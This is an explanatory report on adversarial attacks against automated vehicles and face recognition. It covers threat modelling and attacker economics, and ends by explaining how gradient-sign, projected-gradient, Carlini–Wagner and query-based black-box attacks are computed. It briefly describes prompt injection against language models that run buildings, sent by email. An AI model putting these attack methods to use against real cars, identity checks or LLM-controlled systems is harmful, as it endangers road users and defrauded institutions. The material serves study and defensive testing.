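# Attacks on AI-Controlled Systems and Face Recognition: Methods, Tests, Defences and Criminal Liability

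## AI-controlled systems, face recognition and where they can be attacked

In an AI-controlled system, a trained model's output controls a machine, a building or a service. Examples include a car that brakes automatically for a stop sign and an office block where a language model sets the heating. Face recognition uses a trained model to decide whether a face in an image belongs to a particular person. Attackers can make either kind of system fail by altering what it receives through its cameras, other sensors or instructions, without stealing a password or changing any code.

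Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Much of its vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also runs public tests of face recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of the field. It includes well-known cases such as altered images that sent a self-driving car towards the oncoming lane, and glasses that led a face recognition system to misidentify the wearer.

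*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains to lawyers the two stages of machine learning, training and inference. During training, a program adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the right answers for a large body of data, such as labelled photographs. During inference, the trained model makes predictions about new data. The model's rule for recognising a stop sign comes from training rather than from an engineer's description, and it may respond to patterns that a person would ignore.

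In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples so that the model learns something false. The attacks covered here target systems already in use, whose training is over.

### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

Researchers have attacked the stop sign more than any other target in automated driving, so it is a good running example. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving AI, describes the usual components of an automated driving system. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects. Localisation determines the car's position, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning sets the path and when to stop. A controller then operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

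The camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames. A stop sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width s = fL/D, where f is the focal length of the lens, so at 40 metres it is a quarter as wide as at 10. A detector, a model that finds and labels objects, processes each frame and returns either a box marked "stop sign" or nothing. At long range it often returns nothing even when nobody has tampered with the sign.

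Because detections in single frames are unreliable, the car uses a tracker to link them across frames. The tracker keeps a running record of each object, called a track. It opens a track only after the detector has found the object in several frames in a row, and deletes it only after a run of misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings from real software. Baidu's Apollo opens a track after 4 frames and deletes it after 6 misses; Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5; one research design uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, 6 misses take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres. Forty misses take 2 seconds, in which it travels about 27 metres.

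The planner keeps planning a stop at the line as long as the track exists, so the track needs to last until the car reaches the last point where it can brake in time. That point is v²/2a from the line, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), the distance is 15 metres with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared and about 26 metres with gentler braking of 3.4. If the detector loses the sign closer to the line than that, the car should already be braking.

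Wang and colleagues measured how much this protects. They printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the resulting detection rates into a driving simulator. These were hiding attacks, which aim to make a real object go undetected. Under one of them, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, against 100% for a clean sign. If misses are independent, as they were in the simulation, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all of any given six consecutive frames is 0.096 to the sixth power, or less than one in a million. Across five combinations of attack and detector, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) was about 45% at the detector. It was zero for the whole car, as no attack made the simulated car cross the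 stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

When the same researchers redesigned the attacks around the braking distance, the share of runs that crossed the line rose from zero to around 70% on average, so the earlier result does not prove that tracking makes cars safe. The detectors are also old, which makes the result out of date for current cars. It still shows that a success rate means little unless the reader knows the stage at which it was measured.

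Commercial cars may store a sign for even longer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed its position. A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign. The same design should help an appearing attack, which makes a system detect an object that is not there, because one false detection could persist.

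Not every vehicle has this chain. In end-to-end designs, a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such designs were used only for demonstration, but the industry moves fast and this may be out of date. Anyone assessing a vehicle today should ask its maker which design it has, because an end-to-end network may contain no separate tracker to keep a hidden sign in memory. The risk also depends on whether a person is watching. In Level 2 automation the driver must supervise throughout and can still brake, while a Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to do so.

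### One face, from image to match

Face recognition has its own chain of steps, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. A face detector first draws a box around the face. Alignment then rotates and scales the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. In FaceNet, an older model, alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed two-thirds of the errors. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting. A neural network then reduces the face to a face template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people.

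The last step compares two templates and produces a similarity score. NIST counts a match when the score equals or exceeds a fixed value, the match threshold. The threshold is adjustable, so the same model can be strict in one building and lax in another.

In face recognition, verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be by making one comparison, such as between a traveller's face and their passport photograph. Identification determines which person on a list a face belongs to by comparing it with the faces of everyone enrolled.

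Face recognition can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the system treats images of two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to link two images of the same person. Patrick Grother, who administers NIST's tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single accuracy percentage therefore cannot describe an algorithm. He used the example of unlocking a phone, where a false non-match annoys the owner but a false match gives a stranger access.

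Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines both rates at a given threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that reach it. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 comparisons of the first sort and 100,000 of the second, with these invented results:

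| Match threshold | Same person, rejected (of 1,000) | False non-match rate | Different people, accepted (of 100,000) | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.5% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 2% | 30 | 0.03% |
| 0.70 | 60 | 6% | 3 | 0.003% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The false match rate in the bottom row, 0.00003 as a fraction, is one that NIST has used to set a threshold in its own work.

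A false match rate of three in 100,000 is nearly negligible for a single verification, but identification compares a face with many others, which raises the chance of a false match. If a search against 10,000 people amounts to 10,000 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000, or about 26%. On the same assumption, a search against a million people would produce 30 false matches on average. Real search systems do not behave exactly like this, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) reports identification error rates as functions of both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. It also separates identification from investigation, where the threshold is zero and a human examiner reviews a list of the best candidates.

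The kind of photograph also matters. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in a 2026 update of NIST's verification test, one new algorithm had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on police mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs.

None of these rates measures how often a deliberate attack succeeds. A false match rate measured on pairs of strangers gives the odds that two people happen to match, whereas an attacker may prepare an image to score high. A stricter threshold makes impersonation (being recognised as a particular other person) harder, because the attacker must reach a higher score, but it makes dodging (avoiding recognition) easier, because the attacker only has to stay below the threshold.

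### Where an attacker can reach the two chains

An attacker can intervene at five points.

| Point of attack | Automated vehicle | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Stickers on a sign; an odd object in the road | Make-up, glasses, a mask, a photograph held up to the camera |
| Sensor | Light aimed into the camera; false satellite or radar signals | Light aimed into the camera |
| Data channel | False messages between the car's modules | Prepared video in place of the camera's feed |
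| Model's input | Changed pixels in a digital frame | Changed pixels in an uploaded photograph |
| Instructions | Text that an on-board language model treats as an order | Normally none, since a face matcher takes no orders |

An attacker can change the scene without any contact with the system, and research has concentrated on this kind of attack. Of the pre-2025 attacks on driving AI that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 63% altered the physical surroundings, 27.8% interfered with a sensor, and 11.1% required access to the system's internals or its development. These shares reflect what researchers have studied and do not indicate which attacks criminals use.

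Sensor attacks exploit the physics of the device. The survey describes attacks that use laser pulses to add false points to a lidar scan (lidar measures distance with light), sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser, and a translucent film on the lens. These all corrupt the data before it reaches any model.

The main distinction among attacks on face recognition is whether they target the scene in front of the camera or the data channel behind it. A presentation attack shows the camera a false face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the channel, so a check for masks and paper in front of the lens may be useless against it. Unlike a car, a face recognition system can also be attacked through the stored reference that every comparison needs. A morph, which blends two people's photographs and matches both of them, can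 be stored as that reference long before anyone stands in front of a camera.

Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of others, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. The figure includes only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

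Instructions became a point of attack when language models began to control other systems. A designer gives the model standing instructions, and the system adds material from outside, such as a user's request, an email or words in a camera image. The model receives all of this as one input. Prompt injection exploits this by making the model mistake text or other outside content for instructions. The attacker need not be the user. For example, if the system that runs a building reads an inbox, an attacker can send it instructions by email.

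### Tricking a model and breaking into a computer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the alteration as imperceptible to people, and much early work aimed for that. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues does not require this, and its wider definition suits physical attacks better, because stickers on a stop sign, for example, are visible and only have to look like ordinary vandalism.

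An attacker can learn how a model behaves and supply an input that makes it err, such as an altered road sign. This differs from breaking into a computer, which means getting access that the owner has not allowed, for example through a stolen password or a software flaw. When someone alters a road sign, they get no access to the system, the camera works, the code runs as written, and the access log contains nothing unusual. "You're not doing it by breaking into the system," Calo explained in an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*.

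Passwords and encryption therefore do little against a sticker. A model is also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can often close a flaw by correcting the faulty lines, because its weakness lies in what it has learned rather than in any particular line. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptographic methods. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and they may fail against the next attack.

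An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack, for example by breaking into a car's network to feed its detector false frames. Some cases don't fit clearly into either kind. A person who replaces the camera feed on their own phone during a remote identity check bypasses a sensor without entering the checking company's servers. Whether the law treats that, or a sticker on a sign, as hacking is a separate question, which Calo and colleagues found unclear even under a broadly written American statute.

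## Deciding which attackers and attacks to expect

No system withstands every attacker, so anyone judging a system must first decide which attackers it has to withstand. A face check that stops a teenager with a printed photograph may fail against a gang that submits thousands of altered videos. Security engineers record this decision in a threat model, a written description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do.

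### What goes into a threat model

A useful threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget, number of tries and risk of being caught. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides standard terms for the first three.

The attacker's goal may be an integrity violation, which means making the system produce a wrong output that suits the attacker. Hiding, appearing, dodging and impersonation attacks are all integrity violations. An availability breakdown denies the service to other people, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. For generative AI, such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets past the developer's restrictions. One attack can fit two categories. For example, a false detection that strands a robotaxi is both a wrong output and a loss of service for the passengers.

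In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge falls between these two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

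Security researchers use terms such as "white-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared papers and found that they differ on whether a white-box attacker has the training data. They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system, since an attacker may know everything about a model but nothing about the processing that comes before it.

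The NIST taxonomy divides attackers' access into six capabilities. Four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code. Attackers on a system already in use mostly rely on the other two, altering the model's input and querying the model. Some systems answer a query with a score, which shows the attacker whether the last change helped. Others return only a decision, which makes a working attack harder to find. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the target can prepare the attack on a surrogate model, a similar model that they can inspect, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

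Whether 1,000 queries is a lot depends on the target. They may go undetected on an unprotected online service, but Facebook would probably notice them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook, the first of which looks for automated behaviour. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer stopped them. The number of tries matters because small chances add up, as they do when a system compares one face with thousands. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

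An attacker's budget includes time and skill as well as money. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants altered ten phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords) to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries but finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The third-placed attack would probably be cheaper for a criminal who pays for labour but not for queries.

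Criminals can be expected to attack when they think they will gain more than they lose. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability q, a success is worth V, and the attacker has a chance r of being caught and losing F, an attack is worthwhile when qV > c + rF. A defender can change any of these terms without changing the AI model, for instance by making each try more expensive.

### How a 2019 workshop ranked the threats

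In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop to rank the crimes that AI might enable over roughly the next 15 years. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, 10 people from public bodies such as the police and the Home Office, and 7 from private companies.

Working in groups of four to six, the delegates sorted the crimes on a grid with few places at either end and most in the middle. They did this separately for four dimensions. Harm covered victims and society. Criminal profit meant achieving any criminal aim, including terror. Achievability meant how feasible the crime was. Defeatability, confusingly, scored high when a crime was hard to defeat. The organisers turned grid positions into scores from −3 to +3, averaged them across the groups and rescaled each dimension to a mean of zero. They then calculated:

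severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how bad the result would be. Taking the lower of the two prevents a crime from ranking high merely because it is easy or terrible.

| Severity | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
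| Medium | Military robots; fraudulent "AI" products; data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; cutting people off from online services; tricking face recognition; market manipulation |
| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery of art or music |

The organisers counted 18 crimes, although their descriptions cover the 20 in the table.

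The delegates considered attacks on AI-controlled systems that could cause power failures, traffic gridlock and breakdowns in food supply. They gave these attacks high scores for harm, profit and difficulty of defeat, since complex control systems are hard to defend completely. They scored achievability lower because such attacks typically require detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. That reason is weaker today for systems that language models control, because an attacker may only need to send an email containing a prompt injection.

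Tricking face recognition scored below average for both harm and profit, because the delegates expected it to enable mostly small-scale crimes. The formula adds these two scores, so the severity had to be negative, however easy the attack. The examples behind the rating were phones, police tracking of suspects and border checks, but not remote account opening, where a gang can repeat a trick many times. Using a deepfake to cheat an identity check would also count as audio and video impersonation, which the delegates ranked as the most serious threat.

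The ranking reflects informed opinion in 2019. It contains no probabilities or dates, so nobody can score it as a forecast. The grid also forced the delegates to rank crimes against each other, so "medium" indicates a place on this list, not a moderate risk. With only six groups, the organisers had too little data to analyse disagreements in detail. They acknowledged that the weighting of the four dimensions was debatable and that current events, such as worries about disinformation, had influenced the results. The categories also differ greatly in breadth. One covers everything from power supply to finance, while another covers only small robots that enter a house through the letterbox or cat flap. A company can use the four dimensions but needs to assign its own scores.

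### Whether criminals use adversarial machine learning

In 2018 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* whether bad actors would use adversarial examples against working systems. Many research attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would move the model's output, so the attacker can calculate a damaging alteration instead of guessing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom use gradients because easier methods work.

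In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

The researchers then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022, for the 40 most imitated sites, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and referred them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these before finding 100 that someone might have altered to deceive the model. The phishers' methods were simple and decades old. They had restyled the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20.

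This sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. It would miss an adversarial example computed well enough to make the detector confidently wrong, because that page would never reach an analyst. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, their conclusion on whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The main reply to the sceptics is that research attacks become cheap once someone has packaged them. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, unintentionally supported this argument in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He said that the expense lies in building a tool that can produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, rather than in computing an adversarial example. But someone has to build such a tool only once, and AI models that write software have since made the work cheaper.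 *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) notes that public research toolkits already contain dozens of attack algorithms for images, text and audio. Deepfakes have already been packaged like this, so a fraudster can use face-swapping software without understanding the mathematics behind it.

Even with a packaged toolkit, attackers compute the attack on a model they have, which may differ from the target. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite a 2021 experiment in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge, against 100% with full knowledge. They judge white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm, but they consider black-box and gray-box evasion realistic. Of the eight well-known cases they reviewed,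 the only theft of money was a $77 million fraud on a Chinese tax office, which involved stolen photographs and deepfakes. They still expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they think banks and governments already face a special risk.

Newer evidence has not settled the dispute. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients in such attacks, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no independent search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in models, found no sign of criminals using such triggers, but cautions that this does not guarantee safety. Criminals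 had instead used the simpler method of uploading models that contained ordinary malicious code.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) appears to support the opposing view. It identified 12 real attacks in the AI Incident Database that were missing from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit MITRE. But its worked example is Tek Fog, an app for manipulating public opinion in India, so the count is weak evidence about adversarial examples.

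An attacker who has no gradients to work from can still search by trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Maras notes in *AI crime* (2026) that no standard system for recording such crime exists anywhere, so the public record consists of court cases, press releases and news reports. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. A defender should test against simple tricks first, and take computed attacks seriously wherever the attacker can practise freely and stands to gain a large reward.

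### A threat model for a robotaxi operator

The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* lists three things an attacker may want: to cause damage, hide something or destroy faith in a system. Damage and loss of faith matter most to a robotaxi operator, and these two goals suggest quite different attackers.

One attacker wants the cars to stop, perhaps as a protest or a prank. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because anyone on the street can see what makes a robotaxi stop, and people have already stopped them with traffic cones. The attacker may not even have to fool the system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe earlier research in which real cars stopped for projected human figures because the cars' developers had given human shapes priority.

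The other attacker wants a car to run a stop sign and hit someone. The Belfer Center puts the price at $1.50 for tape, but the harder part is finding a pattern that works on a detector the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker can see how the car drives but not what the detector outputs. Fooling the detector also does not always make the car run the sign, as the older tests by Wang and colleagues showed. Someone determined to cause a crash could more easily remove the sign.

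This attacker gets many tries, though, because the sticker stays up and every robotaxi that passes is another try with no extra work. Suppose 200 robotaxis pass each day and the attack works on one pass in 1,000. If the passes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 18% in a day and 75% in a week. But the cars share the same software and see the same sign, so their failures will tend to occur together. The attacker's disadvantage is having to appear in person on a street that the fleet's cameras film.

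The operator should expect frequent attempts to stop its cars and prepare for rare attempts to make one crash. Because a crash could kill, the operator should test the whole car against an attacker with inside knowledge, which could come from a leak or a former employee. A few test drives without a failure are weak evidence, because it takes about 3,000 independent passes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an altered sign causes fewer than one failure in 1,000 passes. If an on-board language model reads text in the street, the threat model should also include prompt injection.

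### A threat model for a bank that opens accounts remotely

A remote applicant typically films their own face with a phone, and the bank's system compares it with the photograph on an identity document. The attacker wants money, and may use impersonation to open an account in a stolen name, or dodging to open a second account without being recognised as an existing customer. Simple disguises can help. Vassilev and colleagues report that, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

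This attacker starts with little knowledge of the model but has unusually good access. They own the phone, so they control both what the camera sees and the data channel behind it, and can attempt presentation and injection attacks. They can also learn the procedure by applying honestly. The bank tells them only whether it has accepted the application, so each query reveals little, and each may require another stolen identity. That protection disappears if the bank allows unlimited retries, or if its supplier offers a public demonstration that displays similarity scores. Running the model on the customer's phone is riskier still, because the attacker can take the app apart and may gain white-box knowledge.

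The attacker may live abroad and run little risk of being caught, so the cost of each try matters much more. Suppose an account is worth $500 to a gang, each try costs $4 and 2% of tries succeed. Each try then brings in $10 on average, and the gang will continue for as long as it can. If the bank cuts the success rate to 0.5%, each try brings in an average of $2.50, which is less than it costs.

Raff and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much accuracy the bank should give up for a model that resists attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of applications that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Setting the expected losses of the two models equal gives the largest acceptable drop in accuracy:

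z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

When the two costs are equal, this reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and one attack in 1,000 applications, the bank should give up no more than about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. If a successful fraud costs 50 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to 4.5 points. The formula overstates how much accuracy is worth giving up for the resistant model, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and leaves out the extra cost of training.

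The bank should routinely expect stolen documents, masks, deepfakes and injected video. It should test separately for computed alterations to face images if it accepts uploaded photographs, or if attackers can practise attacks on its supplier's model.

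## How adversarial examples are computed and made to work in the physical world

To compute an adversarial example, an attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and searches, within a set limit, for the change that most increases the model's error. The model stays fixed during this search, unlike in training, which adjusts the model to reduce its error.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

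Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters and δ is the change. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises L(θ, x + δ, y*) to push the model towards a particular wrong answer, y*. This is usually harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do. In face recognition, the attacker lowers the similarity to their own stored template or raises the similarity to someone else's.

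The perturbation budget, written as ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure a change. L∞ is the largest change to any single input value, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. None of them matches human perception perfectly. A sticker changes a few pixels by a lot, so it is small in L0 but large in L∞.

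A budget can also be too large for a meaningful test. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under attack with a budget of ε = 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, leaving a classifier no better than guessing. The 70% accuracy was therefore possible only because the attack was weak.

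### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simplest attack from a linear model, in which the score for an answer is a weighted sum of the input values, w·x. Adding a change η gives:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The score therefore shifts by w·η, which is each weight times the change to its input value, added up. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by raising a value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Every term in the sum is then positive. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the result is:

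shift = ε·m·n

The shift grows with n, although no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by 2/255, or two brightness levels in an ordinary image file, the score shifts by about 11.8. If the score is the log-odds of a two-way decision, that shift is enough to take the model from 99.7% confidence in the right answer to 99.7% confidence in the wrong one.

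Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its contributions to the score mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, randomly chosen signs typically shift the score by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less. A supplier who has tested a system only with random noise has therefore learned very little about how well it withstands attack.

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input then takes the place of w, which gives the gradient-sign method:

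η = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker needs only one gradient, which the software used for training already computes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, another network got 87.15% wrong with ε = 0.1. These rates were measured on classifiers alone, using digital images, and the networks are now of historical interest only.

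### Many small steps

The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image. A single large step can overshoot or head in a direction that soon stops helping. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = Π[x(k) + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(k), y))]

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues also start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search from several such points.

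To test whether the search would keep getting stuck at poor solutions, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each of two collections. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses for any one original image were very similar. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The evidence does not prove this, and they acknowledge that the search might miss rare, much more damaging images.

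Testers mainly use the method to measure how a model performs under a fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points compared with the twenty-step result. On a hardened digit classifier, going from one step to 100 steps with 20 restarts raised the error rate from 4.4% to 10.7%.

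A buyer who receives a robustness figure should therefore ask for the budget, how it was measured, and the number of steps and restarts. Without these details, nobody can compare the figure with another supplier's.

### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner instead fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces it:

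minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ)

D is the size of the change, measured in one of the three ways above. The function f is built to be zero or less when the model gives the wrong answer y*, and positive otherwise. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the search changes more than it needs to. The version of f that worked best compares scores:

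f(x′) = max(highest score of any other answer − score of y*, −κ)

These are the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. κ sets how far the score for y* must exceed the next-highest score. With κ = 0, the attacker gets an image that is only just classified as y*, while a larger κ produces a more confident error but requires a larger change to the image.

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the gradient-sign methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The target was Inception v3, then a leading classifier. The table gives the average L∞ change on a scale of 0 to 1, with the attack's success rate against the classifier in brackets.

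| Attack | Any wrong answer | Random wrong answer | Least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Gradient sign, repeated steps | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

A change of 0.004 is one brightness level, too small to see. All three methods could make this undefended network give some wrong answer with a change that small. They differed in targeted attacks, where the one-step method almost always failed. Using the one-step method to test a face matcher against impersonation could therefore make a weak matcher look strong.

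The Carlini–Wagner attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on another network's outputs. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner reached 100% against it. They found that the defence had made the network's raw scores roughly 100 times larger. The resulting probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, which left the older attacks with no direction in which to change the image. Adversarial examples still existed, nearly as close to the original images as they had been without the defence.

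A successful attack proves that a model fails within a given budget, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. A low attack success rate is therefore convincing only when the testers have tried hard to adapt their attack to the defence.

### Attacking a model from outside

All three methods require the gradient, which makes them white-box attacks. An attacker without the gradient must rely on transfer from a surrogate model or on queries to the target.

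Transfer needs no queries, so the target's owner sees nothing until the attack itself. Its weakness is that the attacker cannot be sure it will work. How well it works depends heavily on the surrogate, as Mądry and colleagues found with their hardened CIFAR-10 network. All the attacks in this comparison used seven steps:

| Where the attacker computed the change | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
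| Ordinary copy, not hardened | 86.0% |
| Separately trained copy, hardened in the same way | 64.2% |
| The target itself | 50.0% |

The ordinary surrogate had the same design as the target but was almost useless for attacking it. The surrogate that had also gone through the same kind of training as the target did well over half as much damage as a white-box attack. Details of how a supplier trains its models can therefore help an attacker even if the model itself stays secret. This result is for a hardened target, whereas ordinary models are easier to attack by transfer.

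Attackers can make a change more likely to fool the target model by computing it to fool several surrogates at once or to produce a more confident error. Carlini and Wagner used large values of κ, the confidence parameter, to make examples on an ordinary network that also fooled the distilled one.

Query attacks use trial and error instead of calculating the gradient directly. Estimating one gradient by making a small change to each of 150,528 input values separately would take more than 150,000 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took millions of queries for this reason. The paper's method changes all the values at once in random directions and estimates a rough gradient from the results. This method produced the first targeted attack on Google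 Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service.

The attack still took about 20,000 queries for one Google Cloud Vision image, spread over some 170 gradient estimates, according to *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019). The same method succeeded 93.6% of the time against Inception v3, with up to a million queries allowed per image. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) dropped the gradient estimate in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack picks a random direction from a fixed set, tries adding and subtracting it, and keeps whichever change helps. It needs only the model's confidence scores.

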